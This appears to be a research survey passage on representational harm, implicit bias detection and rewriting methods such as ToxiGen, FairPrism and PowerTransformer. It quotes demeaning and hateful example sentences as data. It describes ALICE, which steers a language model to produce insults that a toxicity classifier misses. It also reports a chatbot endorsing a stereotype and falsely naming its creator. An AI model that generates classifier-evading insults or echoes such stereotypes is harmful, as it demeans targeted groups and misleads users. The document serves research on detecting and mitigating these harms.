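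Demeaning reference presents a person or group as lesser, whether or not the words are rude. Condescension often does this by treating an ordinary quality as a surprise. A backhanded compliment flatters one person at the expense of a group. *FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "You're too pretty to be gay". Comparing a group to animals or children dehumanises it even in mild words, and describing it only as a source of crime or disease can do the same. Rude language need not demean anyone, as when a fan swears in admiration by calling something "the coldest video of all fucking time".

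### Representational harm

Demeaning reference is one kind of representational harm. Under Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 definition, such harm arises when a system presents some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. It differs from the unfair distribution of resources such as jobs and loans, although stereotypes can help justify unfair distribution.

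Blodgett's list of representational harms includes stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Katzman and colleagues adapted it in 2023 for software that labels images. They added treating social groups as natural and fixed, and assigning people to categories without their consent, as when software guesses someone's gender.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* that such lists mix up what a system does with what happens as a result. Speech act theory separates the words of a remark from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question but meant as a request, and its effect may be that somebody passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat representational harm as an effect, which occurs when a remark reinforces a hierarchy that gives some groups more power or status than others. The table lists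 the three kinds of act that they say have this effect, with examples from ToxiGen.

| Act | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Treats a trait as the mark of a genuine member of the group | "Gay men are not very masculine" |
| Demeaning | Sets the group apart to its disadvantage, without making the trait a test of membership | "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" |
| Erasing | Denies a difference that matters socially | "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing" |

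They divide demeaning into 20 patterns, and only two, slurs and general insults, are openly abusive by definition. The others include calling a group immoral, reducing it to its looks, and praising its members as "so brave in the face of so much adversity". A score that mostly responds to open rudeness could miss most of the patterns, though the number of texts missed depends on how common each pattern is.

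The taxonomy also helps explain some bad rewrites. XDetox changed "Bisexuality doesn't exist" to "It doesn't matter!" Corvi and colleagues classify denying that a social category is relevant as a form of erasing, so the rewrite replaced one form of erasing with another.

### Labelling what a remark implies

Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) had people write down the insults that posts implied. For *Social Bias Frames*, they collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and asked three crowdworkers to judge whether each post was sexual, whether it could offend anyone and whether its writer meant to offend. If the post targeted a group, the workers named the group and stated what the post implied about it. For example, "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" implies that women are less qualified.

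A statement like this is more useful for rewriting than a score, because it identifies what the rewrite has to remove. "For a female, you've got backbone" implies that women lack courage, and deleting "for a female" removes that implication and keeps the compliment. "So you make the coffee and he does the work?" implies that the woman must have the lesser job. The whole question depends on that assumption, so no rewrite could remove it while keeping the message.

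The workers agreed moderately well on most questions:

| Question | Pairs of workers who agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post sexual? | 94% | 0.62 |
| Could it offend anyone? | 76% | 0.51 |
| Does it target a group? | 74% | 0.48 |
| Did the writer mean to offend? | 75% | 0.46 |
| Does the writer belong to the group? | 94% | 0.17 |

The last row has high raw agreement but a low alpha because the answer was nearly always no, so workers would often have agreed by chance. The answer still matters a lot for reclaimed slurs and jokes people make about themselves.

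Sap and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to answer the same questions. It reached an F1 score of 79 for offensiveness and 70 for whether a post targeted a group, but it was much worse at generating the implied statement. In one post, a Black pupil misses the trash can with a paper ball and the teacher calls him a disgrace to his race. The workers recognised the stereotype that Black people are good at basketball, but the model generated "black people are trash", probably because the post mentions a trash can.

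Human readers can also get the implication wrong. In one post, the writer admits, "All-female casts bother me," but says they have never noticed the hundreds of films without women. The workers wrote that the post implied women can't play leading roles, and Sap and colleagues counted it as an error when the model found no insult. But the writer may have been mocking people who complain about all-female casts, in which case the model was right.

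Breitfeller and colleagues studied microaggressions, everyday remarks that express prejudice subtly and often unintentionally. They collected 2,934 accounts from Microaggressions.com, the blog that later supplied one of MaRCo's test sets, and sorted the remarks into four themes. The table gives an example of each, with its Perspective score.

| Theme | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing a stereotype to someone | "There's fighting, for you boys, and romance, for you ladies" | 0.10 |
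| Repeating the bias of institutions | "So you make the coffee and he does the work?" | 0.07 |
| Denying that people have different experiences | "Most workplace harassment is an example of women being oversensitive to advances of men" | 0.27 |
| Treating a group as all alike, or a person as outside it | "I don't want another woman boss", followed by a complaint about the current one | 0.17 |

Three annotators who knew the research sorted 200 accounts into these themes with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.46). A simple classifier trained on 1,000 accounts reached an average F1 of 44. It did best on stereotypes, at 58, and worst on the last theme, at 16.

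People who felt insulted had already chosen the accounts, so Breitfeller and colleagues also looked for microaggressions in ordinary Reddit discussions. They expected women and non-binary people to find sexist microaggressions more offensive than men did. Crowdworkers imagined they had written a post and rated how offensive a reply to it was. The researchers trained one classifier to predict the gap between the groups' ratings and another to predict offensiveness in general.

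Workers rated 2,000 comments that the classifiers picked out, and the researchers read the 120 with the largest gaps between the groups' ratings. They found 13 microaggressions (11%), compared with six in 200 random comments (3%). However, the classifier for offensiveness found seven of the 13, and the classifier for the gap found only six. One likely reason is that some sexist remarks offended the men more than the women. Asking the targeted group is therefore important for understanding the harm, but a gap between the groups' ratings is not a reliable sign of a microaggression.

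### When the training labels leave the harm out

A toxicity classifier may miss a demeaning remark because the people who labelled its training data didn't mark such remarks as toxic. If so, training it on better examples should help. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tested this with *ToxiGen*, a collection of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half are toxic and half are harmless, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs.

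GPT-3, an older language model, wrote the statements by continuing lists of similar sentences about a group. For each group, one set of lists was hostile and another harmless. Because both kinds of statement mention the groups equally often, a classifier can't learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. Each statement's label comes from the type of list it continued, so a few labels may be wrong. People who checked a sample judged 94.5% of the supposedly toxic statements in it to be hate speech.

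Hartvigsen and colleagues trained existing classifiers further on ToxiGen, which improved the classifiers' performance by 7% to 19% on three collections of implicit toxicity written by people. This is good evidence that missing labels cause part of the problem, especially since training on machine-written text improved performance on human writing.

About 14,000 of the statements came from a method called ALICE, which sets a language model against a classifier. To produce insults that the classifier misses, ALICE gives GPT-3 a hostile list and scores each possible next word by

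score = 0.5 log p(word) + 0.5 log p(harmless),

where the first probability comes from GPT-3 and the second from the classifier. Suppose GPT-3 gives one word a probability of 0.20 and another 0.10, and the classifier gives the resulting texts a 0.10 and a 0.90 probability of being harmless. Adding logarithms ranks the words by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.02 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so ALICE prefers the second.

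This is very similar to how ParaGeDi steers a paraphraser away from toxic words. The second word may make the sentence kinder, or it may express the same contempt in a way the classifier doesn't recognise. Hartvigsen and colleagues observed both. A toxicity score that falls during rewriting may therefore reflect a real improvement or a better-disguised insult.

Fleisig and colleagues' results also suggest that the choice of training data matters. FairPrism contains 5,000 texts that language models wrote in response to human messages, many of them sexist or homophobic. Three people rated each text for stereotyping and demeaning content. The 206 raters were fairly representative of the United States by gender and race, although too few were Hispanic. Fleisig and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the texts, counting a text as harmful if at least one rater had found it harmful.

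| Classifier | Overall F1 | Detected, stereotyping only | Detected, demeaning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5, trained on hate speech | 0.58 | 64% | 46% |
| Detoxify | 0.60 | 25% | 52% |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | 0.59 | 22% | 47% |

The overall scores are almost equal, but Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's labels, missed three-quarters of the texts whose only fault was a stereotype. ByT5 missed about a third. All three classifiers missed roughly half of the texts that were only demeaning. Some of these misses may be debatable, since a text counts as missed even if two of the three raters found it harmless.

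More recent systems do better on implied hatred, although the results vary widely. In the October 2026 tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the best guard models missed few of the hateful English sentences but flagged many harmless ones. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a language model caught between 42% and 59% of hateful texts, depending on how it was prompted, while a system of several cooperating models caught 75%. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on hateful and harmless texts, was 0.86, so it wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. Its remaining errors included stereotypes that a reader can recognise only with wider social and political knowledge.

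*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o frequently misinterpreted hatred expressed through metaphors. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this may no longer be a serious weakness. These tests cover only hate speech, and a model that recognises implied hatred may still miss condescension or a backhanded compliment.

### When the text lacks the necessary context

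In one FairPrism exchange, a person tells a chatbot "You're too pretty to be gay" and it answers "Thank you!" The answer accepts the stereotype, but a classifier that reads only the answer can't detect this. Better training labels can't help, because the same two words are a harmless reply to most compliments. Fleisig and colleagues therefore showed raters the human message too, and asked whether the model had agreed with the harmful part, disagreed with it or ignored it.

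A developer can easily supply this kind of context, since a chatbot already has the conversation. Other remarks require knowledge from outside it. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, sort implied hatred by the information a reader needs:

| What the reader needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the text | "Black people should just go back to the cotton fields." |
| Knowledge of a hidden target or event | "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea." |
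| Knowledge of the situation | "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." |

The second example may be a joke about enslaved people whom traders threw overboard. For such comments, the system has a language model explain what the comment might refer to, then gives the explanation to a classifier. For comments like the third, it has a language model infer a likely situation. Wang, Tao and colleagues report that their system outperformed earlier ones on four datasets.

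These two remedies differ in how much they can achieve. The history of the slave trade is public, so a language model may already be able to supply it. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) likewise tests whether background information written by language models helps classify Twitter posts. But general knowledge will not reveal what "she" was wearing or whether the speaker admired her. A model can only guess the situation, and a plausible guess will sometimes be wrong, as it will with a stranger's pronouns.

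Telling a model whom a remark is about can help it detect hate speech. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* describes an earlier evaluation in which two older language models detected hate speech substantially better when given this information.

The purpose of the text can also matter. FairPrism's raters said whether each example would make them less likely to use the system for various tasks. In 1,394 of 15,000 ratings, the text would have put them off using the system for emails but not for creative writing, and in 750 the reverse was true. Cruel dialogue may be useful in a story but would be unwelcome in an automatic reply to a colleague.

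### When the harm is a pattern across many texts

Some harms appear only when texts are compared. Suppose two models each write references for 100 women and 100 men. The first calls 50 women and 50 men warm and the rest brilliant. The second calls every woman warm and every man brilliant. Both models write "She is warm", which is harmless on its own. If a classifier scores every reference 0, the models have the same average, although only the second is biased.

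Changing the classifier wouldn't solve this. If it gave "she is warm" a high score, it would also penalise the 50 fair references in which the first model used those words. Only counting the adjectives by gender reveals the bias. Rewriting the references one at a time has the same limitation, because whether to change "warm" depends on how the other references describe people.

Researchers look for such patterns by changing only the group in a prompt. *Position* (2026) outlines a small test with four identities, combining woman or man with Muslim or Christian. In 24 prompts, the model has to describe each person applying for a job as a chief executive, nurse, engineer or teacher, continue a story about them, and explain a conflict they reported at work. The test checks the answers for stereotypes and compares how often the model refuses the same request for each identity, because refusing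 one group more often is unequal treatment even if each refusal is polite and reasonable.

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) gives a formal criterion for such comparisons, which allows the rate of harmful answers to differ between groups only by a set amount. The criterion still relies on judging each answer separately. In the example of the references, the rate would be zero for both genders, so the second model would pass. A test for that bias would have to compare something else, such as how often each adjective appears.

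Patterns can also appear when the prompt doesn't mention a group. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) examines names, pronouns and titles in texts that language models wrote without any instruction about race, gender or sexual orientation. If someone asks a model for many stories about doctors and every doctor is a man, the stories together show a tendency in the model that no single story could.

Film scripts written by people have the same problem. *PowerTransformer* (2020) analysed the descriptions of characters and their actions in 767 English-language scripts. Of the characters whose gender the researchers could infer, 68% were men. Women appeared in an average of 27 descriptions, compared with 34 for men, and were portrayed with less agency, the capacity to act on purpose and change their surroundings. A woman who "daydreams about being a doctor" has less agency than a man who "pursues his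 dream". Neither phrase insults anyone, and a woman in a particular film may well be a daydreamer.

### Rewriting for agency instead of toxicity

PowerTransformer changes how much agency a sentence gives a character. It masks words and fills the gaps, as several detoxification systems do, but it uses a list of verbs that researchers had labelled as showing high, neutral or low agency, rather than a toxicity score.

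The system masks the verbs that determine a sentence's level of agency and gives an encoder-decoder the masked sentence with a label for the desired level. Training combines two losses:

reconstruction loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(x(i) | earlier words of x, masked sentence, label)
paraphrase loss = −(1/m) Σ log p(y(i) | earlier words of y, masked sentence, label)

Here x is the original sentence, with n tokens, and y is a paraphrase of it, with m tokens. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. Reconstruction trains the model to choose verbs that suit the sentence and the label. The paraphrases, taken from film and television subtitles, train it to change the wording around the verb as well. Neither task needs pairs of sentences that describe the same event with low and high agency.

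When the trained model writes a sentence, the system also adds 5 to the logits of listed verbs with the desired level of agency. This multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148. If the model's odds for "strutted" against "wandered" were 1 to 20, they would become 148 to 20, a probability of 88% for "strutted". CondBERT's penalty on toxic words similarly lowers their odds.

The researchers tested these parts on short stories. The agency column gives the share of outputs with the desired level of agency, and the similarity column shows how close the outputs are in meaning to the inputs.

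| Version | Correct agency | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase training only | 30% | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase training with higher logits | 42% | 0.90 |
| Both kinds of training | 77% | 0.96 |
| Both kinds of training with higher logits | 89% | 0.96 |

Paraphrase training alone did no better than choosing among the three levels at random, which is consistent with plain paraphrasing failing to remove toxicity. Adding reconstruction made the largest difference.

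The full system and the back-translation method of Prabhumoye and colleagues had nearly the same accuracy on agency, but human judges called 63% of the back-translated sentences gibberish, compared with 3% to 7% for the other systems. In direct comparisons, judges preferred the full system to every alternative for agency, but preferred the version that didn't raise the logits for preserving meaning.

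Some changes of meaning are intentional. The researchers argue that a faithful paraphrase of a biased description would keep the bias, so the system must be able to change what a character does. It changed "Darla wanted a soft drink" to say that she ordered one, which makes her more decisive and barely changes the story. It also changed "Allie was failing science class" to say that she was taking it, which removes the problem the story may have been about. A novelist can accept or reject such suggestions, but in a biography or news report they would introduce falsehoods.

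In the film scripts, the researchers rewrote only the sentences about women. Before rewriting, high agency was associated with men, with a coefficient of 1.2 in a statistical model that allowed for how much each character appeared. Afterwards the coefficient was −62.6, which means high agency was associated with women, far more strongly than it had been with men. To make the characters equal, someone would have had to measure the whole collection repeatedly and stop rewriting at the right point.

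The evaluation is also partly circular, because the same list of verbs determined what to mask, which words to favour and how to grade the result. The judges' preferences provide independent evidence for the story sentences but not for the films. Still, the experiment shows that masking and reconstruction can work with a definition of harm unrelated to rudeness, if researchers can turn that definition into a signal for the model. Agency suits the method because verbs express so much of it. A backhanded compliment would be harder, since its implication often comes from the whole sentence.

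### The case for keeping toxicity narrow

Developers could widen the definition of toxicity to include demeaning reference, or keep it narrow and measure other harms separately. One argument for a narrow definition is that people agree more about conspicuous features of a text, but this argument is weakened by the fact that people also disagree about what is rude. In Social Bias Frames, annotators agreed most about sexual content, but they agreed only slightly more about whether a post was offensive than about whether it targeted a group. Sap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of hate speech in which agreement was low (alpha = 0.22).

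A better argument is that a single broad score would be hard to interpret. A sentence that scored 0.6 might contain an obscenity, a stereotype or both, and each would need a different rewrite. Fleisig and colleagues recommend separate labels partly for this reason. With separate labels, a developer could see that a rewrite had removed the obscenity but left the stereotype, which a combined score might hide.

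Broad labels could also flag legitimate speech, including speech by the people they are supposed to protect. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compares racist remarks with posts in which Black users recall them. A recollection may repeat the offensive words exactly. The accounts on Microaggressions.com are also recollections, mostly by the people who were insulted. A classifier trained on them without separating the remark from the story could flag people for describing what happened to them.

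FairPrism's instructions address part of this problem by distinguishing a stereotype that a text endorses from one it only mentions. In one exchange, a person repeated the claim that "women should stay in the kitchen" only to say they couldn't understand it. The model replied that women are nurturing and falsely attributed this view to Elon Musk, whom it called its creator. A phrase-matching filter might have blocked the person's question but allowed the model's reply.

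Political opinions raise a harder problem. Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy lists the view that a group "shouldn't get special treatment" as a form of erasing. People may say this out of contempt for the group, but it is also a common position in debates about quotas and public spending. Researchers can reasonably study how such statements reinforce inequality, but deleting or rewriting them would mean taking a side in the debate.

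The concept of microaggressions is also contested. The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld argued in 2017 that researchers had made strong claims on inadequate evidence. Breitfeller and colleagues see their annotators' moderate agreement as a partial answer, since it shows that trained people can apply the categories fairly consistently. It doesn't show that every remark in a category is harmful. One of their examples is the question of why it is offensive for a white person to wear a bindi. A commenter could ask this to dismiss someone's objection or because they want to know the answer, and a system that removed the question would remove it in both cases.
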